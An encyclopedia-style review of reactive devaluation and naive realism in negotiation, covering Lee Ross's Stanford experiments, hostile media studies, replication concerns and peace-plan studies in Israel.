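# Reactive devaluation and naive realism in negotiation and conflict resolution

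## What the two ideas claim and how they are connected

Reactive devaluation is the tendency to think less of a proposal or concession because someone, especially an adversary, has offered it. Naive realism, in psychology, is the conviction that one sees the world as it is, so people who see it differently must be uninformed, irrational or biased. (Philosophers use the same name for a separate theory about perception.) The social psychologist Lee Ross developed both ideas with colleagues at Stanford University, several of them at what is now the Stanford Center on International Conflict and Negotiation (SCICN). They wanted to explain why disputes continue when a settlement would leave both sides better off.

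### Why costly disputes persist

The standard advice for negotiators is that each side should give up what it values less than the other side does and receive what it values more. If a firm cares mostly about being free to change shifts and its workers care mostly about pay, a contract with flexible shifts and higher wages is better for both than a strike. Bland and Ross (2008), in *Relational Barriers*, find this advice in the work of the sociologist George Homans and in Fisher and Ury's handbook *Getting to Yes*, and note that people often fail to follow it. Strikes and lawsuits drain both parties and end in compromises they could have reached at the start. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union spent vast sums and ran great risks in an arms race, although mutual de-escalation would have served both better. Bland and Ross think stubborn leaders and clumsy negotiators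 account for only a few such cases.

The Stanford group used "barrier" to mean anything that stops parties from reaching an agreement both would prefer to the status quo. Mnookin and Ross (1995), in their *Introduction* to the volume *Barriers to Conflict Resolution*, sorted barriers into three kinds. Strategic barriers come from self-interested bargaining, in which each side bluffs, conceals and stalls to enlarge its share of the gains and so reduces the total. Institutional or structural barriers lie in how the parties organise themselves and deal with each other. The parties may have no channel for exchanging information, leaders whose interests differ from those of the people they represent, or a sequence of concessions in which one side has to go first without knowing whether the other will follow. Psychological barriers lie in the way ordinary people perceive and judge, and Mnookin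 and Ross thought these had received too little attention. Reactive devaluation is one of these, along with overconfidence, loss aversion and the wish for justice when only an improvement is on offer. Mnookin (1993), in *Why Negotiations Fail*, had counted four barriers, listing reactive devaluation separately from strategic, principal/agent and cognitive barriers. This earlier scheme has some merit, because some routes to reactive devaluation involve no faulty thinking.

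### Devaluation and bargaining talk

The definition of reactive devaluation contains two comparisons that are easy to confuse. The first is between judgments of the same terms under different putative authors, meaning the person or side that participants in an experiment believe wrote them. The Stanford group made this comparison in its 1986 survey on a nuclear disarmament plan. The second is between judgments of the same terms before and after someone offers them, as in the group's studies of a campus dispute over divestment. Malhotra and Ginges (2010), in *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements*, report from earlier research that negotiators tend to judge identical proposals more harshly after the other party has offered them than before, and more harshly than if they had made the offer themselves. The difference between authors depends on who is offering, while the change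 after an offer could in principle appear even with a friendly or indifferent counterpart.

Negotiators also criticize offers they like as a tactic. A buyer who wants a house may complain about the price even though his private valuation hasn't changed and he would sign tonight if he thought he couldn't get a better one. In reactive devaluation, the private valuation itself falls. The buyer now wants the house less, or trusts the survey less, and may walk away from a deal he would have welcomed a week earlier. The two look alike to the other negotiator. A confidential questionnaire helps to distinguish them because respondents gain little by feigning dislike when the other side won't see their answers, though in a live conflict some people may still answer out of loyalty to their side. The difference matters in practice because a deadline can expose a bluff, but it gives no reason to accept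 to someone who sincerely believes the offer is worthless.

### The three tenets of naive realism

The idea has an ancestor in the sociologist Gustav Ichheiser, who wrote in 1949 that we explain other people's different views by some defect in them, and thereby imply "that our ways are the normal ways". Ross and Andrew Ward turned this into a psychological account in the mid-1990s. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004), in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, who take up that account, put at its core the belief that one's perceptions correspond more or less one to one with an objective reality. People hold on to it in daily life even when they know that perception is constructed. Three tenets follow, here paraphrased from the late statement that Ross gave them in his 2018 career essay, *From the Fundamental Attribution Error to the Truly Fundamental Attribution Error*, which Daily Nous' *Lessons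 on Disagreement from a Psychologist of Human Error* excerpts:

1. I see things objectively, and my beliefs, preferences and priorities follow from what I see. Other reasonable people will therefore share them.
2. If people disagree with me but are reasonable and open-minded, I can bring them round by explaining what the facts are and what they mean.
3. Those who go on disagreeing are unreasonable or irrational, or have fallen prey to some source of bias.

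The second and third occur in sequence. Sherman, Nelson and Ross (2003), in *Naïve Realism and Affirmative Action*, describe a person who first supposes that dissenters lack information and will agree once they have it. This person concludes that ideology or self-interest is distorting the dissenters' view only after the facts fail to persuade them. That conclusion feels justified because the person tried a more charitable explanation first.

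Naive realists often admit that upbringing and experience have shaped their politics. But as Sherman and colleagues describe in the affirmative action debate, they think their own experience gives them insight while an opponent's distorts the opponent's view. They cannot easily reason their way out of this, because holding a belief means thinking it nearer the truth than its rivals. Ross points out in an interview transcribed by You Are Not So Smart that anyone who thought a more idealistic or a more conservative position was sensible would already hold it. The error, if there is one, lies in what people infer about everyone else.

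That inference is not always wrong. Some opponents are biased, and in some disputes one side has better evidence. In an award address covered in APS's *Peace in the Middle East May Be Impossible*, Ross acknowledged that people are right to think ideology and interest shape how others see things, but mistakenly exempt themselves.

Both ideas rest on construal, which is how a person interprets a situation or the terms of a proposal, as distinct from how much that person values the result. In *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal*, Robinson, Keltner and colleagues (1995) separate two lessons about it. The familiar one is that people respond to a situation as they interpret it. The less familiar one is that people make too little allowance for this when they judge others. For example, two delegations may both endorse "land for peace" but have different land, and a different peace, in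 mind. When one of them later balks, the other concludes that it broke its word, although the two may only have understood the phrase differently.

### How the tenets work in a negotiation

Suppose two towns share a river. The downstream town has more people, and its delegates believe water should be divided by population. To them, this is what "fair" means, not a bargaining position. They bring census tables and drought records to the first meeting, expecting to persuade the upstream town mostly with this evidence. The upstream town lives by farming, has its own records, and believes water should go to those who have long used it. Its delegates listen politely but do not change their position. Because the downstream delegates have explained the facts to people who seemed intelligent and still failed to persuade them, they conclude that the farm lobby controls the upstream council.

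Then the upstream council proposes a shared river gauge, with readings open to both towns. Downstream engineers have wanted one for years, and the downstream delegates would welcome the offer from a neighbour they thought reasonable. But they believe the farmers control the council, so they look for a motive and soon decide that upstream wants the readings so it can contest every figure and drag out the talks until harvest. They come to think less of the gauge itself and turn it down. The upstream councillors, who are naive realists too, see that downstream has rejected its own idea and conclude that it is negotiating in bad faith.

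Bland and Ross describe something close to the first half of this story in dialogue meetings. Participants arrive with "misplaced optimism" that the other side will become reasonable once it hears the real situation. Neither side expects to learn anything itself, and when no progress follows, each can become disillusioned even with the other's peace camp. Ross said in the You Are Not So Smart interview that in 40 years of such work, nobody had told him they wanted to meet the other side because they themselves might be wrong.

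The last step, from distrusting whoever made the offer to thinking less of its terms, is the weakest. People can think an adversary is deeply biased and still believe that he is tired, short of money or under pressure from his allies, in which case his offer may be exactly what it appears to be. Naive realism gives people a reason to read an offer with suspicion, but suspicion alone does not make them value the terms less.

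### Six ways an offer can lose value

The first candidate explanation is closer scrutiny. When a concession does not fit what the recipient believes about the adversary, the recipient looks for a catch, such as an omission, a vague phrase or some fine print. Ross (1995), in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, gave this process a prominent place. For example, a recipient might take a promise of withdrawal "as security conditions permit" to mean within months before the adversary offers it, and to mean never afterwards. The recipient's values are the same, but they are now judging what they see as a different plan. Robinson and colleagues, borrowing a phrase from the psychologist Solomon Asch, call this responding to a "different object of judgment". This mechanism depends only partly on naive realism, since even people with no illusions about their own objectivity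 would reread a contract from a hostile party. Naive realism's third tenet adds to the suspicion that prompts the rereading, and its first makes the worse reading seem like the plain meaning of the text.

A recipient can also judge a proposal by who offered it, without considering its terms. The recipient reasons that the other side wants the proposal, so it must be good for them and therefore bad for the recipient's own side. This assumes that the two sides' interests are opposed, which can be correct. Naive realism can make the adversary seem more hostile than he is, but the inference doesn't depend on it.

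Reactance is the tendency to want something more when it is withheld and less when it is freely available. Jack Brehm set out the theory in 1966. Applied to negotiation, it implies that when one side offers X and holds back Y, the recipient will value X somewhat less and Y somewhat more. This requires neither hostility nor a belief in one's own objectivity, since a recipient could know that her tastes are fickle and still react this way. The APS report therefore claims too much when it calls reactive devaluation the most impenetrable barrier "created by naïve realism", because reactance can cause devaluation without naive realism.

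Loss aversion, a finding associated with Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, means that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. Suppose each side in a trade gives up something worth 10 to it and gets something worth 15. If both count losses double, each values the deal at 15 − 20 = −5, so both see a beneficial trade as a loss. Loss aversion hinders exchange in general, but it produces reactive devaluation only when the offer itself changes how heavily the losses weigh, for example by turning a vague prospect of compromise into a definite list of villages, posts or rights to surrender.

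Aspirations can also rise. A side that has demanded the release of 100 prisoners for years, and is offered 100, may ask why it should not have 300. It has learned from the concession that its adversary can be moved, and its old goal becomes the minimum it expects. Some of this is sound inference about how far the other side might go, but it also raises the standard for judging the offer. Malhotra and Ginges, following Ross, note that disputants see any settlement as a loss when they measure it against entrenched aspirations. A recipient in this position can be sincerely disappointed in an offer and still prefer it to the status quo, so a low rating on a questionnaire need not mean that the recipient would reject the offer in a negotiation.

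The last mechanism comes from inside the recipient's own camp. Hard-liners can call any plan with the adversary's name on it a trap, and a leader who accepts it suffers politically at home. Bland and Ross, writing after years of field work, gave such internal conflict more weight than the Stanford group had in its early analysis. They also observed that a weaker party that already feels humiliated tends to respond coolly to a stronger party's unilateral concessions, even when these would improve on the status quo. A leader who likes a plan in private but rejects it in public has not devalued it, so the obstacle is structural. But followers take cues from such rejections and may actually value the plan less as a result.

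These accounts can be told apart, at least in principle. If construal is the only cause of devaluation, the effect should disappear when the terms are too clear to reinterpret, and if hostility is the only cause, it should disappear when the proposal comes from a neutral party or a friend. Malhotra and Ginges cite earlier findings against both predictions, in which people devalued offers with little or no ambiguity and offers from parties they did not regard as opponents. One of the three studies in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) examined the role of construal. Several mechanisms seem likely to operate, in proportions that vary with the dispute.

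### When discounting an offer is reasonable

People have good reason to consider who wrote a proposal. Malhotra and Ginges point out that when a plan's value is uncertain, other people's support for it is evidence about that value, and an enemy's support may well be evidence against it.

Suppose a plan is equally likely to be good or bad for us, and we cannot tell which from the text. Suppose also that our adversary would offer it with probability 0.2 if it were good for us and 0.6 if it were bad. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

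P(good, given the offer) = (0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25.

The offer alone has cut the chance that the plan is good from 50% to 25%, without any bias in the calculation. If the two sides share some interests, so that the adversary would offer a good plan with probability 0.4 and a bad one with probability 0.5, the same formula gives 0.20 ÷ 0.45, or about 44%. The size of the drop depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. If they were equal, knowing who made the offer would leave the chance at 50%.

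This difference can change whether we should accept. Suppose a good plan is worth 20 to us, a bad one −10, and the status quo 0. We should accept whenever the chance of a good plan is above one third. At 25%, the plan is worth −2.5 on average, so we should refuse. At 44%, it is worth about +3.3, so we should accept. A party that faces the second adversary but reasons as if it faced the first discounts the plan more than its authorship justifies, and so rejects a deal that it should accept by its own values.

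The zero-sum assumption, the belief that whatever one side gains the other must lose, is the extreme case. Someone who holds it sees no chance that an adversary would offer anything good for their own side, so they would reject any plan the adversary offered. Malhotra and Ginges quote the American congressman Floyd Spence on SALT, the nuclear arms limitation talks with the Soviet Union. He reasoned that the Russians would accept only a treaty in their own best interests, and that if it was in theirs, "it cannot be in our best interest". Some conflicts over a single indivisible thing are nearly zero-sum, but most disputes involve several issues that the parties rank differently. Such a difference made the bargain between the firm and its workers possible. *Psychological correlates of support for compromise*, by Maoz and McCauley, reports a 2002 national survey of 550 Jewish Israelis. Those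 who saw Palestinian gains as coming only at Israel's expense were more opposed to compromise, but the correlation doesn't show which attitude came first.

An adversary's enthusiasm for a plan can raise its value as well as lower it, because an agreement has to be carried out and a side that thinks it got a bad deal has little reason to do its part. Malhotra and Ginges predicted from zero-sum thinking that Israelis would support a proposed two-state accord less after being told that most Palestinians supported it, but Israeli support did not measurably fall.

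Even a careful reader can discount a plan too heavily by counting the same evidence twice. She reads a vague clause in its worst sense because of who wrote it, then marks down the whole plan for the same reason, though each step looks prudent by itself.

If people rate a plan lower when they believe an enemy wrote it, authorship affected their judgment, but they did not necessarily make a mistake. To show a mistake, an experimenter needs a case where people should infer very little from who wrote the plan, either because its terms are completely clear or because the author has no reason to wish them harm.

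## Experiments at Stanford on offers, authorship and assumed bias

### The disarmament survey

In 1986 Stillinger, Epelbaum, Keltner and Ross stopped people on the sidewalk and asked what they thought of a plan for nuclear disarmament. Under the plan, the United States and the Soviet Union would halve their long-range nuclear weapons at once and get rid of the rest over about fifteen years. The researchers told some people that the plan came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who had proposed it, and told others that it came from President Ronald Reagan or from neutral analysts. Among people who thought it was Reagan's, 90% called the plan evenhanded or favourable to the United States, compared with 80% for the analysts and 44% for Gorbachev.

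When the plan was attributed to the analysts, 80% liked it. Reagan's name raised that figure by 10 points, and Gorbachev's lowered it by 36. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the adversary's name reducing support, although a plan that 80% already liked had little room to gain. Without the analysts' figure for comparison, Americans' trust in their president might have explained the whole gap between Reagan and Gorbachev.

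A rational reader might have answered the same way. If the percentages are treated as one person's degree of belief, she starts with odds of 4 to 1 (80%) that the plan is at least even for her country, and drops to about 0.8 to 1 (44%) on hearing Gorbachev's name. By Bayes' rule, that is the right response if she thinks Gorbachev was about five times as likely to propose a plan that favoured his own side as one that didn't. In 1986 this was not an absurd belief. NATO relied on nuclear weapons partly to offset the larger Soviet conventional forces in Europe, so abolishing them could well have favoured the Soviet Union, and few people on a sidewalk could work out the military balance for themselves. But Gorbachev needed American agreement, so he had some reason to propose terms the other side could accept. Five to one may have been too high, but it is impossible to tell from the survey.

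The survey does little to show which mechanism was at work. The name attached to the plan may have made respondents read the terms more suspiciously, or they may have skipped the terms and judged the plan by the name. Reactance is a poor explanation, because the plan was equally available whoever was named as its author.

### Concessions from a university

The researchers studied a dispute at Stanford in which the source of the proposals, the university, was not an enemy. Students were pressing the university to sell its shares in companies that did business in South Africa under apartheid. The researchers described two compromises to them. Under the Specific Divestment plan, the university would immediately sell its holdings in companies that dealt with the South African military or police. Under the Deadline plan, it would wait two years and then divest completely if it saw too little progress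 in dismantling apartheid. Some students read that the university was about to adopt the first plan, some the second, and some neither.

With neither plan on offer, 69% of the students ranked Specific Divestment as the bigger concession. This rose to 85% among those who thought the university was offering the Deadline plan, and fell to 40% among those who thought it was offering Specific Divestment. In both cases, the majority ranked the plan that wasn't on offer as the bigger concession. General resentment of the university can't explain this, because the university was the source in both cases and the students were comparing two of its possible plans.

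Reactance fits these results well, including the middling figure from the group with neither plan on offer. But the students were ranking the plans by how big a concession each was, and a "big" concession can mean one that the side making it strongly dislikes. If a university has two ways to quiet a protest, it will probably choose the one it minds less. A student who knows nothing else about the plans, and has no hostility toward the trustees, can therefore reasonably infer that the one on offer is the smaller concession in this sense. The result would be clearer evidence of bias if the students had rated how much good each plan would do in South Africa, since the university's choice is weaker evidence of that.

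The group then studied live bargaining, with participants negotiating against a confederate of the experimenters who posed as the other party. The effects went in the predicted direction but were modest. People usually quote the sidewalk and campus surveys instead, in which respondents judged an offer on paper and had no counterpart to question about it.

The researchers also surveyed students before and after the university announced its actual plan, and students rated the plan lower after the announcement. This study had the most realistic setting of the group's campus work but the weakest design. Between the two surveys, students heard a campus debate in which activists had strong reasons to attack the plan, and there was no control group that hadn't heard it. Students may have rated the plan lower because the university had offered it, or because they had since heard good arguments against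 it. The experiment with the two hypothetical announcements avoids this problem because the researchers randomly assigned what each student read.

### Money or authorship

Lepper, Ross, Tsai and Ward used role-plays to see whether people also devalue offers whose terms are clear. Students imagined that they had worked on a professor's research and wanted more recognition for it. The professor could offer them money or third place in the published paper's list of authors. The students' preferences moved away from whichever reward the professor offered.

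A sum of money is unambiguous and a student knows what third authorship means, so construal in the narrow sense, where the recipient reads the words of the offer differently, can't be the whole cause. A wider kind of interpretation is harder to exclude. A student whose professor offers cash may wonder why the professor is keeping the authorship, and decide that a publication credit must be worth more than she had thought. She would then be changing her beliefs about value, perhaps sensibly if she is new to academic life. This explanation works less well when the professor offers authorship and keeps the cash, because a student already knows what money will buy.

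Lepper and colleagues also varied the professor's reputation and earlier promises, both of which can affect the student's opinion of the professor. A bad reputation or a broken promise can add suspicion or grievance, but the basic shift arises in an ordinary working relationship, with someone the student has chosen to work for. It is hard to see how the zero-sum assumption could produce this shift, since the professor and student both want their joint paper to succeed.

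Ward, Atkins and colleagues (2011) later used this kind of role-play in two studies, published in the journal article *Affirming The Self To Promote Agreement With Another*. Participants played a student negotiating with a professor for greater rewards from a joint project. They again rated a concession lower when the professor had offered it than when he had not. Having participants first think about a personal value weakened this tendency, and the change did not depend on their thinking better of the professor or feeling that they deserved more. Ward and colleagues concluded that the intervention worked through motivation more than explicit reasoning. If so, the devaluation probably does not come only from conscious inference about the other side's motives.

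All of these participants were imagining a dispute, so they may have reported what they thought a slighted student would feel. The Stanford investigators wrote in the summary of a later grant, listed on the research funding database Grantome, that most experiments on conflict resolution had used "highly artificial conflicts and negotiation tasks".

### How far apart partisans are, and how far apart they think they are

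The experiments on offers provide little evidence about naive realism, because a student can prefer the reward she wasn't offered without having any view about whose perceptions are objective. The direct evidence for it comes from two other projects, both published with full tables of results.

Robinson and colleagues asked people on each side of an issue to state their own beliefs and then estimate what both sides believed. The researchers expected false polarization, meaning that people would overestimate how far apart the two sides were. They reasoned that each person would see herself as struggling with a complicated reality and everyone else, including her own allies, as following an ideology.

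The first study, in the summer of 1989, concerned abortion. It began with 27 pro-choice and 25 pro-life members of campus groups reading about six women who decided to have abortions and rating how much sympathy they felt for each. Pro-choice members' ratings were about 2 points higher than pro-life members', but pro-choice members had assumed a gap of 3.3 points and pro-life members a gap of 3.7. Pro-life members felt more sympathy for the women than even they had expected of their own side. The members were activists, whose opinions were probably stronger than those of the "typical" partisans they were estimating, which makes their overestimate more striking.

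The activists also rated, from 1 to 7, how much various influences had shaped people's opinions. Pro-life members rated the effect of political orientation at 2.2 for themselves, 4.4 for their own side and 5.1 for the opposing side. Pro-choice members gave 3.8, 4.3 and 4.6 respectively. Both groups named general philosophical beliefs as the strongest influence on their own position, so they acknowledged that values had shaped their views, but they were readier to attribute other people's views to politics.

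People often exaggerate disagreement, but on some questions their opponents disagree with them as much as they think, or more. In a second questionnaire, given to a psychology class, every strongly pro-choice student agreed that restricting abortion would cause more deaths from illegal abortions. Both sides had underestimated how united the pro-choice students would be. The two sides also differed slightly more than either had guessed about whether restrictions would increase the use of birth control or lead to most unwanted babies being adopted.

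In the second study, 23 liberal, 20 conservative and 16 politically neutral students read about the Howard Beach case of 1986, in which Michael Griffith, a young Black man, was killed by a car in New York while running from a group of white men. The students judged whether statements about the case were true. Robinson and colleagues scored their answers from 0 (the interpretation most hostile to the victim) to 100 (the interpretation most hostile to his pursuers).

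| | Liberals' score | Conservatives' score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual answers | 63.2 | 54.2 | 8.9 |
| Liberals' estimates | 68.9 | 32.3 | 36.5 |
| Conservatives' estimates | 72.9 | 36.8 | 36.0 |
| Neutrals' estimates | 74.1 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Most of the error concerned the conservatives. All three groups, conservatives included, placed them well below the midpoint of the scale, on the side hostile to Griffith, when they were in fact slightly above it. The students then read summaries of the closing arguments at the trial. Liberals and conservatives differed much more over these, by 44 points on a measure of how much more accurate they found the prosecution's summary than the defence's. The three groups had assumed a gap of between 86 and 96 points. People therefore overestimated the gap about fourfold on the facts of the case and about twofold on the lawyers' arguments, but the study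 also found substantial real disagreement, especially over the arguments.

The neutrals had no side to defend, yet they exaggerated as much as the partisans did, which is a difficulty for the theory. Robinson and colleagues had predicted this, and concluded that the bias lies in how people see partisans, whether or not they are partisans themselves. That is compatible with naive realism, because a moderate can also believe that she alone sees the complications. But the same result would be expected if people simply applied a crude stereotype of "a conservative" when asked to guess. The ratings of political influence are better evidence for naive realism than the size of the gap, because people making those ratings compared the sources of their own views with the sources of other people's.

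Other researchers have also found this exaggeration. In *Misperceptions in Intergroup Conflict* (2006), Chambers, Baron and Inman tested it in the abortion debate and in party politics. They found that people imagined more disagreement over the values central to their own ideology than over those central to their opponents'. For example, a person who cares most about liberty tends to think her opponents oppose it, when they may mainly care about something else. In *Extremism, Power, and the Imagined Basis of Social Conflict*, Keltner and Robinson surveyed several disputes, including one over the Western canon in university teaching. They reported that partisans with power judged their opponents less accurately than partisans without it did, and that others judged partisans with power more accurately than those without it. Sherman and colleagues extended the research to affirmative action.

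### The same news, hostile to both sides

A negotiator who thinks her opponents are biased may also distrust a fair outsider. Vallone, Ross and Lepper give a reason to think so in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985). They first surveyed 160 registered voters by telephone, three days before the 1980 American presidential election. Two thirds thought the media had been fair, but 89% of those who saw a bias thought it went against their own candidate.

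That could have happened because the voters followed different media, so the researchers next asked supporters of each candidate to rate the same articles. The supporters showed no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of them felt strongly about either candidate, and the election was over, so the researchers looked for an issue that people cared about more.

In the weeks after the massacre of civilians at the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Beirut in September 1982, 144 Stanford students watched the same 36 minutes of American network news about it. They rated the programmes on a scale from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 meaning fair. The 68 pro-Israeli students gave an average rating of 2.9, and the 27 pro-Arab students gave 6.7. Pro-Israeli students also thought 16% of the references to Israel were favourable and 57% unfavourable,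 while pro-Arab students thought 42% were favourable and 26% unfavourable.

Vallone and colleagues distinguish two processes that could explain this. In the first, two people agree on what a programme contained but disagree about whether it was fair, because each compares it with what she takes to be the truth. Someone who believes that the evidence overwhelmingly favours her side will find a balanced programme slanted, which follows from the first tenet of naive realism. In the second, the two people perceive or remember different content. The percentages above suggest that this happened too. Partisans who thought they knew more about the crisis saw more bias, so there is little reason to expect better-informed delegates to be easier to satisfy.

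The study doesn't show that the coverage was neutral. The 49 students with mixed or neutral feelings rated it 3.8, somewhat against Israel, and described the favourable and unfavourable references much as the pro-Israeli students did. If their view is taken as the standard, the pro-Arab students were further from it than the pro-Israeli students. But the main finding doesn't depend on that standard, because one broadcast can't be slanted in both directions overall, so at least one group must have been wrong.

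Vallone and colleagues thought the same processes would affect how disputants see mediators. In the sidewalk survey, however, a disarmament plan from neutral analysts did nearly as well as one from Reagan. This may be because people passing on a sidewalk had no particular stake in strategic weapons, whereas many of the students who watched the Beirut coverage belonged to organisations that took a side. The 80% figure is therefore weak evidence that a neutral author will reassure people in a bitter dispute.

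None of the studies so far measured naive realism and reactive devaluation in the same people. They support each idea separately, and the claim that naive realism helps cause reactive devaluation rests on argument.

### Later tests and the state of replication

The best-known evidence for reactive devaluation is hard to check. In 1991 the manuscript by Stillinger and colleagues was under review at the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, but it appears never to have been published in any journal. Most readers know its results through a chapter Ross published in 1995. The same appears to be broadly true of the role-plays by Lepper and colleagues. Summaries give the percentages but leave out much that a sceptical reader would want, such as the exact questions, whom the researchers excluded and how many other experiments they tried. A summary of a 1997 grant on Grantome proposes seventeen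 studies on naive realism, reactive devaluation and related barriers. It doesn't show which of them were run, but in a programme of that size it matters whether failed studies went unpublished.

In *Psychological Barriers to Litigation Settlement* (1994), the legal scholars Russell Korobkin and Chris Guthrie tested whether framing, a desire for equity and reactive devaluation affect the choice between accepting a settlement and going to court. They ran nine experiments with nearly 450 people and concluded that considerations other than getting the most value can affect that choice, and that how much they matter depends on the circumstances. Because reactive devaluation was one of three barriers tested, this supports the general idea of psychological barriers more than it supports reactive devaluation. The experiments were also small. If participants were spread evenly, each experiment had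 about 50, or 25 in each of two groups. With groups of that size, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large by the standards of social psychology, so they could easily miss a real effect of ordinary size.

Face-to-face bargaining produced more mixed results. In *Dynamic Valuation*, Curhan, Neale and Ross (2004) had pairs of participants negotiate the terms of a student loan, one as the student and the other as a financial aid officer. Ross's involvement meant this was not an independent test, but the theory still partly failed it. The financial aid officers came to like the proposals less after receiving them, as reactance theory predicts, but the students did not. If reactance were a general response to being offered things, it should have appeared in both roles.

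People in the experiment also came to like the proposals they made and those they ended up accepting. Curhan and colleagues attribute this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding attitudes that clash with one's own actions, which people can relieve by changing the attitudes. Exchanging offers can therefore push two parties apart even when neither devalues the other's offers. Suppose a student rates her own proposal at 60 and the officer's at 50. If making her proposal raises her rating of it to 65, the gap grows from 10 to 15, although her rating of the officer's proposal hasn't changed. Studies that compare how people rate an offer from the other side with how they rate the same offer when they make it themselves mix the two effects, so a difference attributed to reactive devaluation may come from people's attachment to their own ideas.

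The researchers also varied whether participants rated the possible proposals beforehand and whether they could talk briefly before the first offers. Both changed the size of the effects and the rate of agreement. In an earlier working paper of the same title, Neale, Ross and Curhan (2002) report that both also changed how satisfied people were with the settlement. Because rating proposals beforehand affects the negotiation, it complicates the obvious method of measuring reactive devaluation, which is to ask for ratings before and after an offer.

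A limited search up to December 2026 found no preregistered replication of the disarmament survey, the divestment experiments or the role-plays. (In a preregistered study, researchers commit to a method and analysis before they see the data.) Preregistered studies on related questions do exist, and show, for example, that people overestimate how threatened their opponents feel in an argument. Researchers have also found the hostile media effect many times since 1985, so the evidence that partisans misjudge each other and third parties is stronger than the evidence that they devalue offers.

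Zwaan, Nosek and Errington, with many co-authors, tried to replicate 274 positive claims from social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018. They succeeded with 151, or 55%, using samples large enough that they should rarely have missed an effect of the original size. That figure can't simply be carried over to the Stanford experiments, which date from the 1980s and 1990s, though the 274 claims had all at least passed journal review.

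## Experiments with peace proposals in live conflicts

Maoz and colleagues asked Jewish and Arab citizens of Israel to judge peace plans that Israelis and Palestinians had written. These participants would have to live with the results of a peace plan, whereas the Americans who judged Gorbachev's disarmament plan on a sidewalk had no particular stake in it.

### The same plan under another name

In the first of three studies, Israeli Jews rated an actual Israeli peace plan. Those who believed the Palestinians had written it rated it lower than those who believed their own government had. This could happen without bias against the Palestinians, because a text drafted for one party can sound odd coming from another, and readers who sense that something is off may rate it lower for that reason.

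In the second study, Jewish and Arab Israelis both rated a Palestinian plan, and each group liked it less when the researchers credited it to the other side. This makes it unlikely that the ratings changed simply because the text suited one author better, since both groups' ratings would then have moved in the same direction.

The second study also compared Jewish hawks, who opposed compromise with the Palestinians, with doves, who favoured it. Israel had a dovish government at the time. When a plan was attributed to that government, hawks saw it as relatively bad for their own people and good for the Palestinians, but doves did not. The same attribution led Arab respondents to the opposite conclusion from the hawks', that the plan was bad for their own people and good for the adversary.

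Nationality alone doesn't determine who counts as an adversary. The hawks distrusted a government of their own nation, apparently because they expected it to concede too much. Even a hawk who believes that ministers mean well but are naive has some reason to take their support for a plan as evidence that it gives too much away. A government trying to make peace can therefore reduce support for a plan at home, as well as across the border, by putting its name to it.

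The third study examined the role of construal, or how people interpret a plan. Malhotra and Ginges cite the research as evidence that authorship can still matter when people have a detailed description of the plan. This suggests that missing information is not the whole cause, but a detailed plan isn't necessarily clear, and a long passage on security arrangements gives a suspicious reader more to interpret. Researchers also can assign the author at random but not the interpretation, so it is hard to tell whether people dislike a plan because they interpret it negatively, or dislike it because of its author and interpret it negatively afterwards.

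### How large the effect is

In *Lingua Franca as a Hidden Barrier to Conflict Resolution*, Grant and colleagues (2022) showed 307 Jewish Israelis a plan to rebuild trust and security cooperation. The Palestinian Authority would act against armed groups, and Israel would stop deporting Palestinians and demolishing homes as punishment. The researchers wrote the plan themselves and checked beforehand that either side could plausibly have offered it. They varied the plan's stated author and the language, which was either Hebrew or English. Respondents rated the plan on a 1-to-9 index that included how good it was for Israel and whether they agreed with it.

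| Putative author | Rating in Hebrew | Rating in English |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli delegation | 6.32 | 5.19 |
| Palestinian delegation | 5.57 | 4.55 |

Across both languages, the Israeli delegation's plan averaged 5.78 and the Palestinian delegation's 5.09. The gap is about a third of a standard deviation, so an experiment with 25 people in each group would usually fail to detect it.

Attributing the plan to Palestinians had a larger effect on how good respondents thought it was for Palestinians, raising that rating from 5.59 to 6.74. If respondents had treated every Palestinian gain as an equal Israeli loss, the ratings for the two sides should have moved by similar amounts. Respondents also rated the Palestinian delegation about 1.8 points lower than the Israeli one on qualities such as honesty and warmth, but rated the plan only 0.7 points lower when it was attributed to Palestinians.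 These scales measure different things, but the comparison suggests that only some of people's distrust of an author carries over to how they judge the terms.

Language mattered more than authorship in this experiment. The Palestinian plan in Hebrew did slightly better than the Israeli plan in English. Two further studies, one of them preregistered, used only the Palestinian delegation. They found gaps between languages of about half a point and two thirds of a point, compared with just over one point in the first study. In the third study, people who read the plan in English reported more hatred and less sympathy than those who read it in Hebrew. But Grant and colleagues gave each person the whole questionnaire in one language, so the effect may come from thinking and answering in a second language rather than from appreciation of Palestinians for writing in Hebrew.

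Right-wing and left-wing respondents reacted alike to the author's name, which seems to conflict with the earlier result for hawks. But the labels were different, and a right-wing reader couldn't tell from "the Israeli delegation" which Israeli camp wrote the plan. The sample also had a larger share of left-wing, secular and educated people than the Jewish Israeli population.

Some people dislike peace plans for reasons other than who wrote them. *Intergroup Sentiments, Political Identity, and Their Influence on Responses* (Kahn, Liberman and colleagues, 2016) examined Jewish Israeli students' feelings about the conflict, as well as the putative authorship of one proposal. Students with more hatred and anger, and less compassion and guilt, tended to respond less favorably to a general plan for ending the conflict and to smaller cooperative projects. They also thought less of the wisdom and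 patriotism of people who supported the plans. Most of these associations remained after the researchers controlled for political identity. The low opinion of supporters resembles the third tenet of naive realism. But hostile feelings could cause both this low opinion and the rejection of the plans, so the study is weak evidence that one leads to the other.

### When the other side accepts

People can also judge an offer by how the adversary responds to it. *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction to a concession* (Maoz, 2006) describes an experiment in which Israeli Jews read a news report about a concession their own side had proposed. They viewed the concession more favorably when they read that the Palestinians had rejected it than when they read that the Palestinians had accepted it. Only doves showed this effect, perhaps because hawks already disliked the concession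 too much for the news to matter.

The doves' reaction makes some sense, since an adversary who accepts an offer might have accepted less. But it creates a problem for the side making the offer, because its own supporters of compromise like a concession less once they learn that the adversary has accepted it.

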